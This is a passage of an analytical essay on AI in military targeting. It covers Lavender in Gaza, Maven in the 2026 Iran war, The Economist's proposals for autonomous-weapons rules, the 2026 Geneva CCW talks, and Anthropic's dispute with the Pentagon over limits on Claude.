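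That last denial is hard to reconcile with a public presentation in February 2023 by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence branch. The officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology.

The rest of the dispute may be smaller than it looks. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the army was describing how its tools and procedures should work, while the officers were describing what happened in the first weeks of the war. He notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. Its own announcements imply great haste, with 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. If ten lawyers were on duty at a time, as Elliott guesses, each target would have had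 less than 17 minutes of one lawyer's attention.

In a reply beneath Elliott's article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that scholars should treat anonymous sources with extreme caution. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the checks were thorough. The "nightmarish vision" plausibly describes how the army approved many low-ranking targets early in the war. Outsiders don't know how many strikes it fits, because the army has not given them access to its systems.

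### Who was at fault, the software or its users?

Two months later The Economist's briefing had a different emphasis, saying that if the reports about Lavender were true, the fault lay in "over-expansive rules of engagement and lax operators", with no sign of a "pathology" in the software.

Much of the evidence supports this. Officers chose the score at which a person became a target and reportedly lowered it. Commanders allegedly accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant and more than 100 to kill a senior one. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the army used AI to find more targets faster when it could have used it to choose them more carefully. Noah Sylvia, its author, blames any failures of accuracy "solely on human choices". The +972 report said the army had stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. Without those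 assessments, nobody could use Lavender's mistakes to improve it.

But Human Rights Watch found weaknesses that better users could not easily have fixed. It thinks Lavender relied on "positive unlabelled learning". In this method, programmers give an algorithm data on people the army already suspects and on a much larger population whose status is unknown. The algorithm works out what the suspects have in common and looks for the same traits in everyone else. A book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, suggests that such traits might include sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Civilians fleeing bombs also repeatedly change phones and addresses, so such a tool may become less reliable just when an army relies on it most.

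Other tools had poor data too. To estimate how many civilians remained in each part of Gaza, the army tracked more than a million mobile phones by the masts they connected to. This method is imprecise even in normal conditions, and Israel had cut off the electricity that people needed to charge their phones. A commander could have bombed a district full of people because the map showed it as empty. Population figures that the army apparently published online by accident matched a ten-year-old census.

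The briefing was right about who was responsible, but it understated how much the software contributed. Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, told +972, "The problem is what the AI lets militaries do." The software produced a list so long that spending 20 seconds on each suspect seemed reasonable. An analyst with two hours might notice that a suspect had changed his address because his house was gone, but would not notice in 20 seconds.

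### Iran: from data to strike

The war on Iran brought the same questions to a larger country and a better-documented system. In its March 2026 report, The Economist described how America's Central Command, with headquarters in Tampa, Florida, turns information into air strikes:

1. Intelligence staff assemble a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. It includes "no strike" lists of places such as schools and hospitals.
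2. A "weaponeer" chooses a munition for each target, such as a bunker-buster for a buried site. Software estimates the chance of destroying it and simulates blast, heat and fragments to predict the harm to civilians.
3. Lawyers review targets and explain the consequences of hitting them, but they have no veto. "The ultimate lawyer is the commander," said a former American commander.
4. Planners combine the targets into a war plan, and operations staff break it down into orders that typically look two days ahead. A person approves each target, except in emergencies such as a mass of incoming missiles.

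Maven speeds up nearly all of this. If an Iranian writes on Telegram that a missile-launcher has just driven past the house, Maven can match the message with satellite readings of Iranian military radios. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the possible target then appears on a screen inside a yellow box, and a user selects it, compares nearby aircraft and weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike in the same program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 American soldiers using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. The European general who spoke of going from ten targets a day to 300 told The Economist that the aspiration was 3,000.

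Israel's planners astonished the Americans with the target bank they had already built. It held thousands of Iranian sites, each listed with the munitions needed to destroy it. The method dates from the Yom Kippur war of 1973, when Soviet-made missiles inflicted heavy losses on Israel's air force and it began to collect data on them systematically. In 2006, during a 34-day war in Lebanon, generals complained that the bank had "run out of targets", and military intelligence extended the method to every kind of target. The European general said that Israel gives its software more autonomy to generate targets than he would ever have been allowed to give.

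A target bank goes out of date as soon as people move. An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes in Gaza killed civilians, it was often because Hamas had left a building and families had moved in. The army rechecked its targets, but not often enough.

Something similar probably happened at Minab, in southern Iran. On February 28th, the first day of the war, a missile, probably an American Tomahawk, hit a girls' school there and killed 175 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. According to a preliminary American assessment described by the Arms Control Association, intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school, and the building ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed people for the error and told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely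 to have caused it.

The distinction does little to excuse the system, because a "no strike" list protects a school only if someone has added the school to it, and faster software can still act on an outdated record. America had also cut the staff who might have caught the mistake. One official said that Hegseth had cut the number of Pentagon staff working to protect civilians by 90%. The team inside Central Command had shrunk to a third of its earlier size, with the heaviest losses among those who helped plan strikes. The official said that doing more at the planning stage leaves less reason to worry about incidents like the one at Minab.

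### Harm per strike and harm per day

The Economist argued in the same report that the American and Israeli systems are far better than their predecessors at minimising civilian casualties per strike, but it gave no figures. Its review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), includes figures both for and against this claim. In one case, American forces were about to fire when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When Maven was tested on the same video, it found him in less than one second.

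Maven's software did much worse in unfamiliar places. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. In Ukraine, snow and tanks with their turrets blown off confused the software. Long after Maven arrived there, it was still making ten false detections per square kilometre, which would come to 30,000 on a stretch of front 100km long and 30km deep. People discard most false detections before they become targets, but this takes time.

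A simple illustration, with invented error rates, shows why the time matters. Suppose that a headquarters has 20 staff-hours a day for reviewing targets.

| Targets a day | Review time for each | Daily mistakes if 10% are wrong | Daily mistakes if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 hours | 1 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 4 minutes | 30 | 15 |
| 3,000 | 24 seconds | 300 | 150 |

If better software cut the error rate from 10% to 5% while the number of targets rose from ten to 300 a day, each strike would be half as likely to be a mistake, but daily mistakes would rise from one to 15. Keeping them at one a day would require an error rate of a third of 1%. The Economist's claim about each strike could therefore be true while more civilians died.

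If software gathers the data, analysts may have many more hours for review than the illustration suggests. Drew Cukor, the marine who founded Maven, says that they used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. But commanders decide whether analysts can use the extra hours for review, and in Gaza the officers described relentless pressure to produce more targets.

Gaza also casts doubt on the claim about individual strikes. Israel had some of the most advanced targeting software in the world and exceptionally dense surveillance, but Sylvia describes a high rate of civilian deaths per strike compared with other conflicts. Software that predicts how many bystanders a bomb will kill can help a commander choose a smaller bomb, but he can also use it to confirm that the predicted deaths are within his limit.

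Target lists can grow, so daily totals matter. Israel expanded its target banks after 2006 because its generals had run out of things to hit. If an army's list were fixed at 13,000 targets, daily totals would be misleading, because striking them all in one month instead of ten would add no mistakes, and halving the error rate would halve the harm.

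## Rules and limits: what The Economist has proposed

Since 2012, The Economist has been proposing rules for the makers of military machines and for the commanders who decide how long a target list gets and how carefully it is checked. Some of its later proposals are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones.

### Blame, logs and moral machines

The Economist made its earliest proposals in *Morals and the machine* (2012), a leader on robot ethics. It expected weapons to move from having people in the loop to having people on the loop, and then to face moral choices, such as whether a drone should fire on a house where its target is hiding if civilians may also be sheltering there. The leader's opening, which Innovation Toronto reposted, described HAL, the computer in the film "2001" that tries to kill its crew because its orders conflict.

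The Economist wanted the law to settle whether the designer, programmer, manufacturer or operator is at fault when an autonomous strike goes wrong. Machines would therefore have to keep logs detailed enough to explain their decisions. The Economist recognised that this might rule out artificial neural networks, which learn from examples. If a machine follows written rules, an investigator can find the rule that made it fire. A neural network's behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted in training, so a log can show what the sensors detected and what the network decided, but not why.

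Armies adopted neural networks anyway, using them to recognise tanks from drones and in the language models added to Maven, so a strict version of the 2012 rule would forbid much of today's military AI. But a log can help investigators assign blame even if it doesn't show how the software works. Those investigating the strike on the school at Minab, for example, would want to know who last checked the building's record, when, and who approved it as a target.

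The Economist also wanted robots' moral judgments to "seem right to most people", and suggested studying how people respond to ethical dilemmas. That may work for driverless cars, but in a war, people on opposing sides are likely to disagree about what seems right.

Carnegie Council's *The New Assassination Bureau* (2012), an essay published that November, started from the leader and reached a gloomier conclusion. Nicholas Rengger, a political theorist, and his co-author argued that the ethics of war depend on people fighting it. Armies have long debated how much danger they may impose on civilians to protect their own soldiers, as NATO did over Kosovo in 1999, and any answer weighs some people's lives against others'. If machines replace the soldiers, they argued, nobody can think properly about that question, and making the robots behave better would not help.

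This proves less than the essay claimed. An army that risks only machines can no longer excuse endangering civilians by citing the need to protect its own soldiers, which makes the moral question easier. The people under attack and those who order it are still human. The essay is more convincing on the practical danger that a government finds it easier to kill when its own soldiers are safe. By late 2012 American drones had killed more than 3,000 people whom America designated as terrorists, many of them in countries where it was not officially at war.

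In January 2019 The Economist called weapons "tools used by humans, not moral agents". Seven years earlier it had expected machines to assume moral agency, or at least appear to. If a weapon is a tool, the people who send it into battle remain responsible for what it does. But users can usually predict what a tool will do. If an officer could not have foreseen what a weapon would attack, it seems unfair to blame him, yet there may be nobody else to blame. Treating weapons as tools therefore works only if there are rules about which weapons officers may release and where.

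### Control without a ban

Governments were then discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. More than two dozen states wanted a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons". Most big powers, including America, Russia and Britain, thought the existing laws of war were enough. France and Germany led a group that wanted more openness and scrutiny, and The Economist sided with them.

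The Economist reasoned that the laws of war already require armies to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. Both judgments depend on context, which machines handle badly. But a treaty would be hard to write, because nobody could say how long a drone may hover, ready to strike, before it is no longer under human control. It would also be hard to monitor, because the difference between a weapon under human control and one outside it might be "a few thousand lines of secret code".

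The Economist proposed rules for how armies use autonomous weapons. The farther or longer a weapon can roam, the more important it is that a person can supervise it and step in. If the communication link fails, the weapon should hold fire or return. When something goes wrong, people should be able to understand how the machine reached its decision. Countries should also adopt a Franco-German plan to share information on how they assess new weapons, let others watch demonstrations and agree on a code of conduct. This last proposal was weak, since France and Germany wanted a code that left room "for national interpretations", as Joshi's accompanying briefing, *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*, pointed out.

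Supervision is also hard to define. Roff and Moyes, whose warning The Economist later applied to Gaza, said that meaningful control requires an understanding of the context, the ability to intervene in time and someone who is accountable. The briefing considered how this would apply to the kind of robot warplanes that Britain and France were exploring. Whether an aircraft was under meaningful control could not be settled by inspecting it at the factory, because the same aircraft could meet the standard over an empty sea but not over a town, depending on who was supervising it and what came into its path.

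### Which weapons count as autonomous?

In 2019 Switzerland classed as autonomous any weapon that acts in "partial or full replacement of a human in the use of force". Britain included only those "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". No weapon in service or being designed could do that, so a government using the British definition could truthfully say it had no autonomous weapons.

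The Red Cross's and the Pentagon's definitions are closer to each other. In its 2021 position, the Red Cross defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. Once switched on, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 uses a similar test but adds a separate category, "semi-autonomous", for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected.

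The definitions give different answers for three systems used in recent wars.

| Definition | Drone that locks on to a target its pilot picked | Harop drone hunting for radars | Lavender, which scored people as possible targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (2019) | Yes, in part | Yes | Arguably |
| Red Cross | No | Yes | No |
| Pentagon | No, semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| Britain (2019) | No | No | No |

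Only the Swiss wording might cover Lavender, because another part of it mentions the "targeting cycle". The Economist argued in 2024 that software for choosing targets matters more than killer robots. If so, a treaty could ban everything the Red Cross or the Pentagon defines as an autonomous weapon without restricting the more important technology.

### The case for a treaty and the case against

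Advocates of a treaty base their first argument on the laws of war. In 2019 researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that counted autonomous systems, called target recognition "rudimentary" and the detection of people "very crude". Judging whether an attack is proportionate is harder still, because it means weighing lives against military aims. Major Kathleen McKendrick of the British army said this was beyond even sophisticated machines, so an army would have to make such judgments before it fired anything.

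Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch objects to autonomous weapons even if they become accurate. She says they "could not appreciate the value of human life", and so would violate human dignity. She relies on the Martens clause of 1899, which requires new weapons to comply with "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". In its briefing, The Economist called this a strong argument but "hardly legally watertight", since public conscience has often adapted to new weapons. Scharre worries instead about a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to each other and escalate, as trading programs have done in stockmarket crashes.

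Opponents reply that the law already covers any new weapon, and that governments should carry out the legal reviews it requires. They also say that today's faults should not determine permanent rules. Some think machines might behave better than soldiers, who break the laws of war. A Samsung sentry gun once deployed on the border between the two Koreas, for example, could recognise raised hands and a dropped weapon as surrender. India objected in 2019 because it feared a treaty like those on nuclear weapons, which would keep a decisive technology from countries that did not yet have it.

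Compliance is the harder problem, because inspectors would struggle to detect a difference that lies in software. Rules might still work without inspections. The CCW's protocol against blinding lasers has no inspectors, and investigators could learn something about autonomous weapons from wreckage and from the kind of logs that The Economist wanted in 2012. But autonomy is much more useful than blinding lasers ever were. General Sir Richard Barrons, a former British commander, expected states fighting for survival to give up human control so that they could send machines to war instead of their children. Recent history supports his prediction. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

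### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW dates from 1980 and has five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature". By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

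That month all 128 accepted a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The text may have settled less than its unanimous acceptance suggests. A legal analysis, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

In October seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 that would end with a draft protocol. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days over 2027 and 2028. On October 29th 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

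The review conference in November agreed on less. Members will "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, because some countries objected to the word "negotiate", The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported. America, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference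 had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Support for binding rules has grown. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour by the time of the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, whereas about two dozen wanted a ban in 2019. But a binding treaty need not be a total ban. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, expects the talks to determine which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow with restrictions. The controls short of a ban that The Economist prefers would fit into such a treaty.

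Some observers want to restart negotiations outside the CCW, where no single country could block a treaty. The landmine treaty came about that way. The rules might be stricter and arrive sooner, but they would bind only the states that signed, and America, Russia and Israel would have little reason to sign.

### Lessons from the bomb

In September 2019 *Artificial intelligence and war* asked whether deterrence, arms control and safety measures, the three methods that had contained nuclear weapons, would work for AI.

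Nuclear deterrence worked because both sides knew that a nuclear war would be catastrophic, but nobody knows what AI would do in a war. It might help a surprise attack or spoil one, and The Economist thought the death toll could be anything from zero to millions. Arms control relied on each side being able to see what the other had, but the satellites that can count missile silos cannot see software. Inspecting a warhead does not make it less powerful, whereas an enemy who studies an algorithm may learn how to beat it.

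The Economist wanted AI to have safety precautions similar to those for nuclear bombs, which engineers design not to explode if an aircraft drops them too early. It said the software should reflect human values, resist attempts to fool it and be as explainable as possible.

Safety also benefits an army even if its enemies do nothing, because a weapon that its own side does not trust is of little use. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre gives the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. People were in the loop both times, but they did not understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, America in effect took the Patriot out of service for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

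But some precautions take time, and The Economist expected armies to cut corners in a confrontation. Keith Dear, an intelligence officer in Britain's air force, doubted official promises of human supervision. He said in *Artificial intelligence is changing every aspect of war* (2019) that people would probably be "both out of the loop and off the team".

By June 2024 The Economist expected AI-powered war to marginalise international law. *AI will transform the character of warfare* proposed only a few limits. It said China should accept America's call to rule out AI control of nuclear weapons, and governments should keep hotlines between people because a crisis might move too fast for ordinary diplomacy. It also said armies should build into their software the restraints that human commanders take for granted, such as valuing civilian lives and not attacking the satellites that warn of nuclear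 launches, since a country that lost those satellites might think a nuclear attack had begun.

The nuclear proposal has made the most progress. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither government wanted a machine to make that decision and neither can check the other's software. It was also narrower than the one America, Britain and France made in 2022, which promised human control over actions critical to "informing" such decisions as well as carrying them out. A president who ordered a launch because software had wrongly reported incoming missiles would not be breaking the 2024 promise.

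Built-in restraints have a different weakness, which is that somebody has to choose the limits. The Economist asked how many civilians it is acceptable to kill in pursuit of a valuable target. Software that perfectly enforced the limits Israeli commanders allegedly set in Gaza would still have allowed all the civilian deaths within them. A ban on striking particular satellites is easier to build in, because there are few of them and their use does not change as a building's can when it becomes a school.

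### When the link is cut

The 2024 leader also called AI "the solution to jamming", because it lets a drone home in on its target after losing contact with its pilot. It added that cutting this link should soon let armies use many more cheap munitions. The Economist did not mention that five years earlier it had wanted a weapon that lost contact with its operator to hold fire or return.

The conflict is fairly small for a drone that locks on to a target. The pilot has already made the choice, and at 100km an hour the drone covers the last 2km in 72 seconds. That is very little roaming, and in its 2019 leader The Economist called for more supervision the farther and longer a weapon roamed.

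Ukraine's Hornets, which hunt for supply trucks far behind the front, are much closer to what The Economist had in mind. If they had to turn back whenever they lost contact, Russia could protect a convoy with a jammer. Joshi's briefing explained in 2019 that human control needs a steady flow of data, which an enemy can jam, hack or cut. The leader published with the briefing did not say why an army at war would accept a rule that rewarded its enemy for disrupting that flow.

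A compromise would let a disconnected weapon finish attacking a target that a person had picked, but not choose a new one. The Pentagon adopted this rule in 2012 for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. It would allow drones that lock on to a chosen target, but not a jammed Hornet that searches for its own. The Red Cross would let some autonomous weapons select targets, within limits on what they attack, the area they cover and the time they operate. A Hornet might then attack military trucks on one stretch of road for an hour, if no civilians were there. But the Red Cross also wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time, which they can't do when its connection is jammed.

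### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to keep its own limits on the use of Claude. It had signed a $200m contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and he later gave Anthropic until February 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On March 3rd Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. These details come from the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

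The Economist took Anthropic's side in a leader that March. Dario Amodei, the firm's chief executive, argued that AI was too unpredictable for armies to take people out of the loop, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do. The Economist thought the government should have written clear rules, and that punishing a firm for raising concerns would encourage a race to the bottom. OpenAI had already made a deal closer to what the Pentagon wanted.

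The leader disclosed Anthropic's sponsorship of the "Insider" shows, which is worth bearing in mind when reading it. But it also said that Anthropic had weakened its own safety protocols under competitive pressure, and it mentioned an embarrassing leaked memo by Amodei.

The Pentagon's side deserved more space than it got. Voters can remove a government that fights badly, but not a software supplier. President Donald Trump made a cruder version of this point when he accused the firm of trying to "dictate" how America fights. The Economist's 2019 principle, that those who put a weapon on the battlefield answer for it, also places the main responsibility on the army. But the newspaper's 2012 editorial listed the manufacturer among those who might be at fault, and a firm that could share the blame has a reason to restrict how customers use its product.

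Hegseth carried out the threat that The Economist had wondered might be bluster, and the courts have split over it. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation of Anthropic unlawful. On September 25th an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, which rested on a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national-security risk in its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The restriction covers only defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. The Economist had expected a broader ban on doing business with those contractors.

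The appeals court ruled on whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude, but did not decide how much autonomy a weapon should have. The Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress's approval.
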